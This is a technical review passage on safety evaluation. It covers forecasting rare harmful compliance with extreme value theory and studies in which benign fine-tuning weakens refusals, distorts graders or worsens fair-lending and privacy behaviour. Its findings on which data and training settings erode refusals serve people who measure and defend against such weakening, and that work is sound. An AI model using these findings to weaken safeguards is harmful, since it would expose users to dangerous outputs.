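Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Their method replaces the yes-or-no result for each prompt with a probability, so a refused prompt can still show how close the model came to complying.

The developer begins by estimating an elicitation probability for each test prompt. This is the probability that one sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour, which is p(x) when that behaviour is compliance. These probabilities are often tiny and span many orders of magnitude, so Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score,

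ψ(x) = −log(−log p(x)),

using natural logarithms. A higher probability always gives a higher score. A probability of one in ten thousand scores about −2.2, and a probability of one half scores about 0.4.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For a wide range of distributions, the logarithm of this share falls approximately along a straight line among the highest scores:

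log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the fitted line to −(log n + b)/a, the score that only one prompt in n would exceed, and convert this score back to a probability. This probability is their forecast of the highest p(x) among n prompts.

For example, suppose a developer scores 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line passes through −2.5 for the top 1 in 100 and −2.2 for the top 1 in 1,000. Those scores correspond to probabilities of a compliant response of about 0.0005% and 0.012%. The line rises by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in prompts, so it reaches −1.6 for the top 1 in 100,000. The developer may not have seen a single compliant response, but can expect one prompt in a deployment of 100,000 to have about a 0.7% chance of producing one.

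The same line also gives the share of prompts whose probability of compliance exceeds a chosen threshold. Combined with the rest of the measured probabilities, it gives the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment complies. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The team made forecasts from small subsets of these prompts and compared them with the highest probability that any prompt in a larger subset would elicit the information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value.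 Across all combinations of small and large subset sizes, 72% did.

They compared this with a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to the negative logarithms of all the probabilities, so typical prompts influence the forecast as much as extreme ones. The straight-line method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

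The straight-line method could still be badly wrong. Its average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for the log-normal method. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The errors were small in absolute terms because most of the probabilities were close to zero.

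In this main test, the elicitation probability was the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which software can calculate from token probabilities without sampling any responses. This figure understates p(x), because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and searched each for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In some cases, no prompt in the test drew such instructions more than half the time, but a prompt in the larger set did. The method correctly predicted this in 75% of those cases. Sampling at this rate for 10,000 prompts takes at least a million responses.

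### Methods from 2026

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of responses needed by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each response by how probable it is under the original model relative to the copy, which is called importance sampling. With this method, they could estimate probabilities of about one in ten thousand from 500 responses. The method counts any answer that the grader labels harmful, so it does not depend on one target sentence, but it requires access to the model's weights.

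They used these estimates to predict the highest risk among prompts they had held back, and the predictions followed the measured values closely. But they had split their 7,725 rephrased prompts at random, so different wordings of the same question could appear on both sides of the split. Predicting the response to a new question is harder. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate individual small probabilities, which a developer could also use as inputs to Jones and colleagues' method.

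*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, using only prompts and responses. If one prompt in ten passes a first level of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those a third, the final event has a probability of one in a thousand. The procedure concentrates its sampling on the prompts that have passed each stage, and needs as few as 200 responses. Eshra and colleagues tested it on overlong and repetitive output, including overlong output from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not on refusals. They generated the prompts artificially, and warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

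Williams and colleagues instead used real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next response, and counted how often a grader found forbidden content or other misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 25.1 responses with hateful content per 100,000, up from 17.8 for the previous model. The actual rate after release was 39.0. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate for a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts did so in 7.

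For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of the rates themselves were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Such a simulation also needs recent conversations, which most customers who fine-tune a model do not have. With public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent traffic. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

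### When the prompts, the users or the model change

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Williams and colleagues found that this assumption held tolerably well from one GPT-5 release to the next. Using older conversations accounted for an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any category, and their largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. A customer who moves a model from general conversation to legal advice may see a much bigger shift in prompts.

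Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one kind of risky prompt makes up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The fitted line then describes only the other prompts, so the forecast is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two prompt distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, provided the deployment is large enough.

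They found errors of this kind when they applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The size of these errors may not carry over to refusals, because the test did not measure compliance with harmful requests. Still, the results show that a developer cannot treat the tendency to overestimate, which Jones and colleagues observed, as a safety margin.

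Jones and colleagues also assume that users do not adapt, but real users often ask again after a refusal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance may be much higher if they reword the request each time, because wording changed the probabilities so much in Angell and colleagues' experiments. A forecast for 100,000 independent prompts does not apply to 100,000 prompts that users wrote in response to earlier refusals.

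Finally, the fitted values of a and b apply only to one fixed model. Fine-tuning replaces p(x) with p′(x), which gives every prompt a new score and may change which ten prompts score highest. The new scores cannot be worked out from the old ones, as the earlier example of the memorised book showed.

Schwarzer and Niekum showed that even light training can change the shape of the line. They fine-tuned a small model to make its highest scores easier to forecast while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. Its token probabilities on ordinary prompts hardly changed, but the squared error of the forecasts on toxic WildChat prompts fell by a factor of 3.2. Ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to improve the forecasts and could just as well make them worse. A developer can score the same prompts on the tuned model and fit a new line, but only after doing the training whose effect they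 wanted to predict.

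## Controlled experiments with ordinary fine-tuning

A developer can measure how fine-tuning affects refusals by running the same test on a model before and after the training. If nothing else differs between the two runs, the training caused any change in the results. Researchers call such a change safety drift, whether refusals become rarer or more common. The experiments below concern benign fine-tuning, in which the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken refusals.

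### The first result, from 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that benign data can make a model answer requests it used to refuse. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. Each run lasted one epoch, or one pass through the data. Fine-tuning of this kind looks for the weight change Δθ that minimises

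−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where θ is the weights of the starting model (the model before the fine-tune), and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, user message and desired answer in example i. Minimising this sum makes the desired answers more probable. The formula has no term for refusals, so they can weaken without making the result any worse by this measure.

The test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories based on uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5.

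| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

The starting figures vary because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the team used in both training and testing. Within each pair, only the fine-tuning differed, so the experiment shows that benign training can cause the change, but not which property of the data was responsible. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against training for harmlessness.

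Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data only partly helped. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

### Sixteen combinations of model and training data

Later experiments compared more models and more kinds of data. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing such changes, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. Their company, Lexsi Labs, offers commercial licences for it. To demonstrate the library, they fine-tuned four open models on mathematics, computer code and Dolly, and two of the four on medical and legal data as well, for a total of 16 combinations of model and data. Every run used one epoch of LoRA at rank 16, with the same learning rate and random seed.

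They measured refusals with seven benchmarks and averaged the seven refusal rates. The table shows the change in that average, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
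| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, but the size of the fall depended on the model and the data together. Training on code cut Llama-3.2-3B's average refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, but cut Qwen3-4B's by only 0.3 points. Someone who averaged the other three models' results for code would have predicted a fall of about 39 points for Qwen3-4B.

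Rating some models as generally more fragile than others would not help either, because the difference between two models varies with the training data. Llama-3.2-3B lost 1 point more than Qwen3-4B after training on maths, 13 points more after Dolly and 64 points more after code. The smaller of the two Llama models lost more than the larger one in four domains but less in the medical domain.

The maths results look more regular, with falls of no more than 5.6 points. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports "substantial safety degradation" in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2.8 points in SafeTune's maths run. Maths and Dolly may differ because of the form of their answers. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which scores training examples for risk, found that open-ended questions with long answers were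 more likely to weaken refusals.

Seth and colleagues ran each combination once, with one seed, so their table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a more informative design that uses five seeds for every fine-tune. The choice of test prompts also adds uncertainty. If the prompts in SafeTune's seven benchmarks were random draws and the refusal rate was near 70%, the margin of error on a change would be about 2.3 points either way. The 0.3-point fall is therefore indistinguishable from no change. The choice of prompts could not explain a fall of 64.5 points, and the seed very probably couldn't either.

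The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench's prompts and 22.1% of AdvBench's. Different grading methods may explain part of that gap. SafeTune uses a trained grading model for HarmBench, but for AdvBench it only checks whether the response opens with a stock refusal phrase, so it may miss refusals that a fine-tuned model has learned to word differently.

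In a separate case study, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations, and the order of the two benchmarks was reversed. The refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench. The model's score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who checked only medical ability would have seen nothing wrong. When the team asked this model how someone could take controlled drugs from a hospital cabinet without leaving a record, it repeated a stock sentence about regulations, neither answering nor refusing.

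### A credit-risk assistant

In their other case study, Seth and colleagues built an assistant for judging loan applications by fine-tuning a model on 1,035 loan decisions. They tested it on general harmful prompts and on prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules. They also counted how often it justified a decision by citing a protected attribute, such as the applicant's sex or religion.

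| Stage | Refusals, general prompts | Refusals, fair-lending prompts | Responses citing a protected attribute | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After repair of the weights | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After repair and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

Refusals fell by 4 points on the general prompts, a drop that a developer might accept in exchange for better loan decisions. On the fair-lending prompts, refusals disappeared, and almost every response now cited a protected attribute. Seth and colleagues describe this as a collapse that the general benchmarks did not detect.

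However, the starting model already refused only 8.3% of the fair-lending prompts and cited a protected attribute in two thirds of its responses. Fine-tuning made this poor result worse, but the developer would have needed a fair-lending test even without fine-tuning.

The fall in fair-lending refusals is also weaker evidence than it looks. The paper does not give the number of prompts, but every percentage in the two fair-lending columns fits a test of 24. In that case, the starting model refused two prompts and the tuned model refused none. If fine-tuning had no effect, the probability of a difference at least that large would be about 0.49. By the zero-failure formula from the previous section, 24 prompts without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.7%, which is higher than the rate measured before fine-tuning. The rise in responses citing a protected attribute,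 from 16 to 23 of 24, is harder to explain by chance (a probability of about 0.02).

The attempted repairs show the same gap between general and specific tests. The team first edited the weights and then added steering, which alters the model's internal activations while it generates text. Together these raised general refusals to 97.5%, higher than before fine-tuning. But the model still cited protected attributes, the failure most relevant to a lender, in 83.3% of its responses, compared with 66.7% for the starting model.

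### The language of the training data and of the test

Most of these experiments trained and tested models in English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) varied both the training language and the testing language. They generated 1,000 harmless English examples modelled on Dolly, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and had a model translate them into eight other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Irish and Tagalog. They trained six small models on each version, using three seeds and averaging the results.

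The test used SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts, in English and in the training language. Native speakers corrected the translated prompts, and software translated the models' responses back into English for grading. The table gives compliance rates for three of the models, so a higher number means fewer refusals.

| Model | Training language | English test, before and after | Test in training language, before and after |
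|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2%, 65.5% | same test |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2%, 72.0% | 17.7%, 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2%, 76.8% | 16.6%, 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5%, 38.4% | same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5%, 49.5% | 13.2%, 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5%, 50.5% | 23.0%, 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2%, 69.8% | same test |
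| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2%, 72.5% | 65.7%, 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2%, 36.5% | 42.3%, 4.8% |

Training Llama-3.2-1B on Hindi made it comply with harmful prompts more often in English and less often in Hindi, so a test in one language would have misled a developer about the direction of the change in the other. A larger model, Gemma-3-4B, hardly changed in English after training on English. After training on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. A developer who tested only the model trained on English would not have seen this increase. Yet in SafeTune's run on the original Dolly data, Gemma-3-4B's refusals fell by 26.4 points in an English test. The two teams used different examples, settings and benchmarks, and nobody has worked out which of these explains the difference.

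Qwen3-0.6B probably did not become safer when its compliance fell. It also complied less with harmless prompts, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged the model in general. SORRY-Bench counts nonsense as refusal, so such damage lowers the compliance rate. After five epochs of training, compliance often dropped to zero across the models, which the team also attributes to a collapse in ability.

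Translation quality limits what the Irish results can show. Reviewers found 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with 2% or less for every other language. For both Irish and Tagalog, only 74% of the sampled responses kept their meaning when software translated them back into English.

### Settings that change the result

Hawkins and colleagues also varied the strength of the training. LoRA software multiplies the added term BA by a constant, α/r, where r is the rank and α is a number the developer chooses. The results in the table come from a strong setting, α/r = 8. With α/r = 2, the ratio in SafeTune's recipe, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in the English test still rose considerably after training on English, from 30.2% to 44.1%, compared with 65.5% at the stronger setting.

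The training setting affected the size of the change, which dataset raised compliance more, and even whether compliance rose or fell. Portuguese training raised Gemma-3-1B's English compliance more than English training did with the strong setting (72.0% against 65.5%), but less with the gentler one (36.8% against 44.1%). Training Llama-3.2-1B on Hindi lowered its compliance in Hindi from 23.0% to 13.7% with the strong setting and raised it slightly, to 25.3%, with the gentler one. A ranking of datasets by risk may therefore hold only for the training setting used to produce it.

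Other training settings matter too. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but more epochs did not necessarily. *Objective Matters* (2026) compares six training objectives, the formulas that training tries to optimise. The choice of objective made little difference to safety after a small amount of training, but more as training increased. SafeTune's table covers a single recipe, and Seth and colleagues warn that its patterns may change with longer training, full fine-tuning or a different rank.

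### Personal data and failures outside the test

Companies often fine-tune assistants on their customer records. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, tested whether such data can damage a model's handling of personal information. They fine-tuned six models, some open and some closed, on five datasets. The features of the data that did damage included exposure to information about users, emotional conversation, training for helpfulness, and debugging code that prints a program's internal variables.

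The tuned models passed personal information to software tools inappropriately and carried it into contexts where it did not belong, but they still did well on standard safety benchmarks. This shows, as the credit-risk case did, that a standard safety score can stay high while a behaviour outside the test gets much worse. Goel and colleagues measured how the models handled information they already had and did not count refusals of requests for someone's private details, so their results don't show that personal data in the training set makes a model stop refusing such requests.

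### Which categories change

A developer responsible for one category needs to know whether fine-tuning weakens all refusals together or some before others. The most detailed breakdown comes from *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), which studied guard models rather than assistants. After WildGuard, one of the guard models, was fine-tuned on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, its overall attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. This rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an output graded unsafe.

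Hossain and colleagues write that the rate rose in 14 of 22 categories, but their figures by category show 11 rises, 2 falls and no change in 9. The largest rise was in malware and hacking, from 10% to 40%. They suggest that fine-tuning erodes safety more readily in categories where the guard was already close to its decision threshold.

Simple arithmetic makes the idea plausible. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of failure by ten for every prompt. A prompt's chance of failure would then rise from 1% to 9%, or from 20% to 71%. The second increase is far larger in percentage points, although the odds grew by the same factor. If this were the only effect, a developer could find the vulnerable categories before fine-tuning by looking for those that already failed occasionally.

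The WildGuard figures do not support this. Six categories began with no failures, and their failure rates rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the other sixteen. The rate for hate and harassment rose from 0% to 18.8%, while the rate for economic harm stayed at 10%.

The categories are too small to settle the question. All the percentages are consistent with categories of 10 or 16 prompts. In a category of ten, zero failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 25.9%, so a category that appears safe may still be close to the threshold. The rise in malware would be from one failure in ten prompts to four in ten. A difference that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if nothing had changed, and it is the largest of 22 differences. Detecting a true rise from 10% to 40% in a single category takes about 29 prompts per model. If the developer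 tests all 22 categories, it takes more than 50 prompts per model in each.

Results for guard models may not carry over to assistants. WildGuard normally outputs a classification, not an answer to the user. When the team labelled its outputs to 20 harmful prompts as if they were a chatbot's replies, 65% were neither refusals nor compliance even before fine-tuning. Another guard, Granite Guardian, refused 85% of those prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards, but it did not comply with any of them either, as its outputs had become incoherent. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains a model on a task that assistants already do but guards normally don't.

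The evidence on assistants is older. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened refusals more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. This happened in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, with every benign dataset they tried. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that training Llama-3-8B on reasoning and on medical conversations increased harmful responses most for malware, fraud and political campaigning. WildGuard's results agree on malware but not on fraud, where its failures fell from 10% to zero.

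The two assistant studies agree, so random variation in training is an unlikely explanation. But both used the same test, with the same 30 prompts per category. If the fraud prompts happen to be milder or more ambiguous than the child abuse prompts, refusals of fraud requests will look fragile in every model, even if they aren't fragile in general. Testing each category with new prompts would help show whether the difference comes from the category or from the particular prompts. Thirty prompts also allow only a coarse comparison, since distinguishing a category with 20% harmful responses from one with 50% takes about 36 in each.

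The assistants' failure rates before fine-tuning also cannot explain which categories weakened. Before the Alpaca run, GPT-4 gave the top harmfulness score to only one of Llama 2's 330 responses. Nearly every category started at zero by that measure, so the test gave no sign of which would weaken most. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training, or the pretraining data, may have covered some categories better than others. Developers seldom publish enough detail about either for an outsider to check.

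### From small open models to larger ones

Most of these experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, because a researcher can train dozens or hundreds of versions. Hawkins and colleagues evaluated more than 350. The effect also appears in somewhat larger models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one epoch of training on Dolly substantially raised the average harmfulness of responses, to 0.300 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning rate was 25 times SafeTune's, so ordinary runs might do less damage.

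Model size does not determine whether a model becomes more or less compliant either. When Hawkins and colleagues trained models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on English and Hindi data, Llama-3.1-8B became more compliant in English, while the two Qwen models became less compliant. Smaller models in each family had changed in much the same way.

There is little evidence of this kind for the leading commercial models. The closed models that Goel and colleagues tuned still did well on standard safety benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers more often after benign training, but the version that Qi and colleagues tuned dates from June 2023. The GPT-4o results on copied books come from a later commercial model, but the fine-tuning was not ordinary.

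Results from small models may overstate or understate what would happen in a current model, which has had different and probably more extensive safety training. The provider's fine-tuning service adds another unknown. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could choose was the number of epochs, and OpenAI screened the data they uploaded. Outside researchers using such a service cannot vary one part of the training at a time while holding the rest fixed, as Seth and colleagues did.

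## Repeated and outside evaluations of tuned models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained each model once, on data they had chosen for the experiment. These experiments don't show how much a safety score would change if someone repeated the same fine-tune, or whether the models that companies and universities release change in the same way. Researchers have since audited released models and repeated fine-tunes with small variations. Their safety tests often give different results, and a developer has to work out which differences are due to error.

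### An audit of 100 models

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed the safety behaviour of 100 models. These included widely used medical and legal models that other organisations had fine-tuned, as well as controlled fine-tunes of open models and the models they started from. A released model, unlike a controlled fine-tune, may differ from its starting model in several ways, for example because its developer trained it in stages or added safety examples. Comparing a released model with its starting model therefore shows how the behaviour users get has changed, but not which step caused the change.

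Khan and colleagues used both general and field-specific safety benchmarks. The changes after fine-tuning were large and varied from model to model, and models frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others. The team concludes that evaluating the starting model cannot replace evaluating the tuned one. Who must do the retesting is discussed later.

A mixed result is weak evidence by itself. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, and a team compared the two models on k independent tests. Each test would still show a small rise or fall by chance, and the probability that they did not all move in the same direction would be

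1 − 2^(1−k).

If each test score is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, independently of the others, the probability that some scores rise while others fall is 50% for two tests and 94% for five. Almost any tuned model given several tests will therefore seem to improve on some and worsen on others, even if its behaviour has not changed. The audit's finding matters because the changes were large, and chance rarely produces large contradictions.

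*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also compared released medical models with their general-purpose counterparts, and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on model size. In the controlled runs by Seth and colleagues, medical data lowered refusals in both models they tried. Developers therefore can't predict whether a released model is more or less safe than its counterpart just from knowing that it has had medical training.

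### The same fine-tune, five times

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measures how much a safety score varies when nothing important changes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Dolly and Alpaca without safety-related questions. They made both datasets 14,624 examples long so that the number of training steps would be the same. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, for five epochs each time, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after every epoch. The safety score was the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts that the model complied with.

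They first tested one tuned model five times at a temperature of 0.7. The scores differed, as expected, since untuned models are also unstable, but the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the variance of a response, p(x)[1 − p(x)], is greatest when p(x) is one half. Fine-tuning that moves prompts from near-certain refusal towards one half therefore makes the score both higher and noisier.

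Changing the training seed added more variation. A Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of the prompts under one seed and 82% under another. With 440 prompts, random sampling of responses gives scores near those values a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five tests of one unchanged model would span less than 5 points on average. The 9-point gap partly reflects chance, since it is the largest in the study, but sampling alone would rarely produce it.

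A range of 9 points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, a developer comparing two datasets would need to fine-tune about ten models on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, but most published comparisons use only one model per dataset.

The direction of the change was much more consistent than its size. Compliance rose substantially in all four combinations of model and data, with every seed. Temperature had a less consistent effect. The Llama models complied more often on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one model could have concluded the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear difference.

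Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from the training data or the training method. They had the Llama model answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Compliance was far lower than after training on the original answers, and after one epoch on the self-written version of Dolly it was below the starting level. LoRA and the reduced numerical precision of the weights were the same in both cases, so the original answers must have caused most of the damage.

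The starting point is hard to interpret because the team describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions, which have had much less safety training, if any. If the team used those versions, the rises may not carry over to finished assistants.

The team also tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the tuned model complied less often than the starting model. The team saw a reference to a safety evaluation in OpenAI's training log and suspects that the company adds protection either during fine-tuning or when the model responds, but an outside evaluator cannot tell which. Partway through, OpenAI flagged the team's account for political campaigning, almost certainly because SORRY-Bench has ten prompts on promoting political beliefs. The team dropped those prompts and continued with the other 430.

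### When the model answers with a single letter

A follow-up from the same institute shows that a safety test can have a flaw that repeating it does not reveal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually pick training settings arbitrarily, while developers pick those that make the model best at its task. They therefore chose four datasets with answers that software can check, and added Alpaca for comparison with earlier work. They trained chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on each dataset, with four LoRA settings and five epochs.

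Their safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts: the 440 in SORRY-Bench, the 200 harmful ones in XSTest, and 1,200 from BeaverTails. Llama Guard 3 graded the responses for most results.

The share of unsafe responses generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were close to their starting levels, Qwen3-4B was safer than before, and only the small Llama model was worse on average. Accuracy on the task was usually highest at the last epoch, so a developer would probably release that checkpoint. A researcher who stopped after one epoch to save money would have tested the model near its least safe point, at a checkpoint few developers would use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers.

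Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, do not fit this pattern. ARC consists of multiple-choice school science questions to be answered with a single letter, and BoolQ consists of questions to be answered "true" or "false". After training on either dataset, some models answered every prompt in that dataset's format. One Llama model replied "FALSE" when asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder.

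Llama Guard labelled many single-letter responses unsafe, although a single letter neither refuses a request nor helps with it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think this happened because the pairs of prompt and response were unlike anything in the grader's training data. A single letter also gives the grader little to read except the harmful prompt, which may have influenced the label. After ARC training, the unsafe rate rose from 27.01% to 48.74% for the most accurate Qwen3-4B checkpoint, and from 6.80% to 35.76% for Qwen3-8B. Much of the increase came from the models losing the ability to write sentences, but a reader who saw only these rates would conclude that training on school science questions had badly damaged their refusals.

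Another grader can make the same failure look like an improvement. SORRY-Bench counts nonsense as refusal, so a model that answered "C" to every prompt would score as perfectly safe. Something similar may have happened in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), where Alssum, Itani and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to label film reviews as positive or negative. Its attack success rate afterwards was only 6.2%, compared with 46.4% after training on code. If the model answered harmful prompts with a label, the rate would be low even if it refused nothing.

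To find such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to another language model. For a response with n tokens t₁, …, tₙ, it is

exp[−(1/n) Σ log q(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)],

where q is the probability that the other model, in this case GPT-2, gives each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Incoherent text scores much higher. Among the Qwen3-4B checkpoints, the unsafe rate rose with perplexity. The team recommends always reporting the two together, or rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, because a model trained to choose letters might still choose harmful ones.

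Checking that a tuned model runs properly can miss a model that gives useless answers. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) excluded 10 of 264 tuned models because the software computed invalid probabilities for them, and analysed 235 after further filtering. A model that answers "C" to every question produces valid probabilities, so it would pass the probability check.

Incoherent responses can also distort the evaluation of a repair. SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA meant to preserve refusals, cut Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate after ARC training from 6.51% to 1.75%. It also made the responses more coherent, so the rate may have fallen partly because the grader had ordinary sentences to judge.

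### Refusing less without doing more harm

Even when responses are coherent, two graders may measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues graded the responses of their Alpaca-trained models with both Llama Guard, which labels responses safe or unsafe, and SORRY-Bench's grader, which labels whether the model complied. Compliance rates were generally higher than unsafe rates, because a model can answer a dubious request harmlessly. For the small Llama model, the two rates often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth epochs, it complied more often, but Llama Guard rated a smaller share of its responses unsafe.

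This helps resolve an apparent conflict with Fraser and colleagues, who measured harmfulness as compliance and found that it rose or stayed level as training continued. By that measure, the small Llama model got worse with further training in both studies, and it appeared to recover only under the other grader. The studies' learning rates also differed by a factor of ten, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the conflict.

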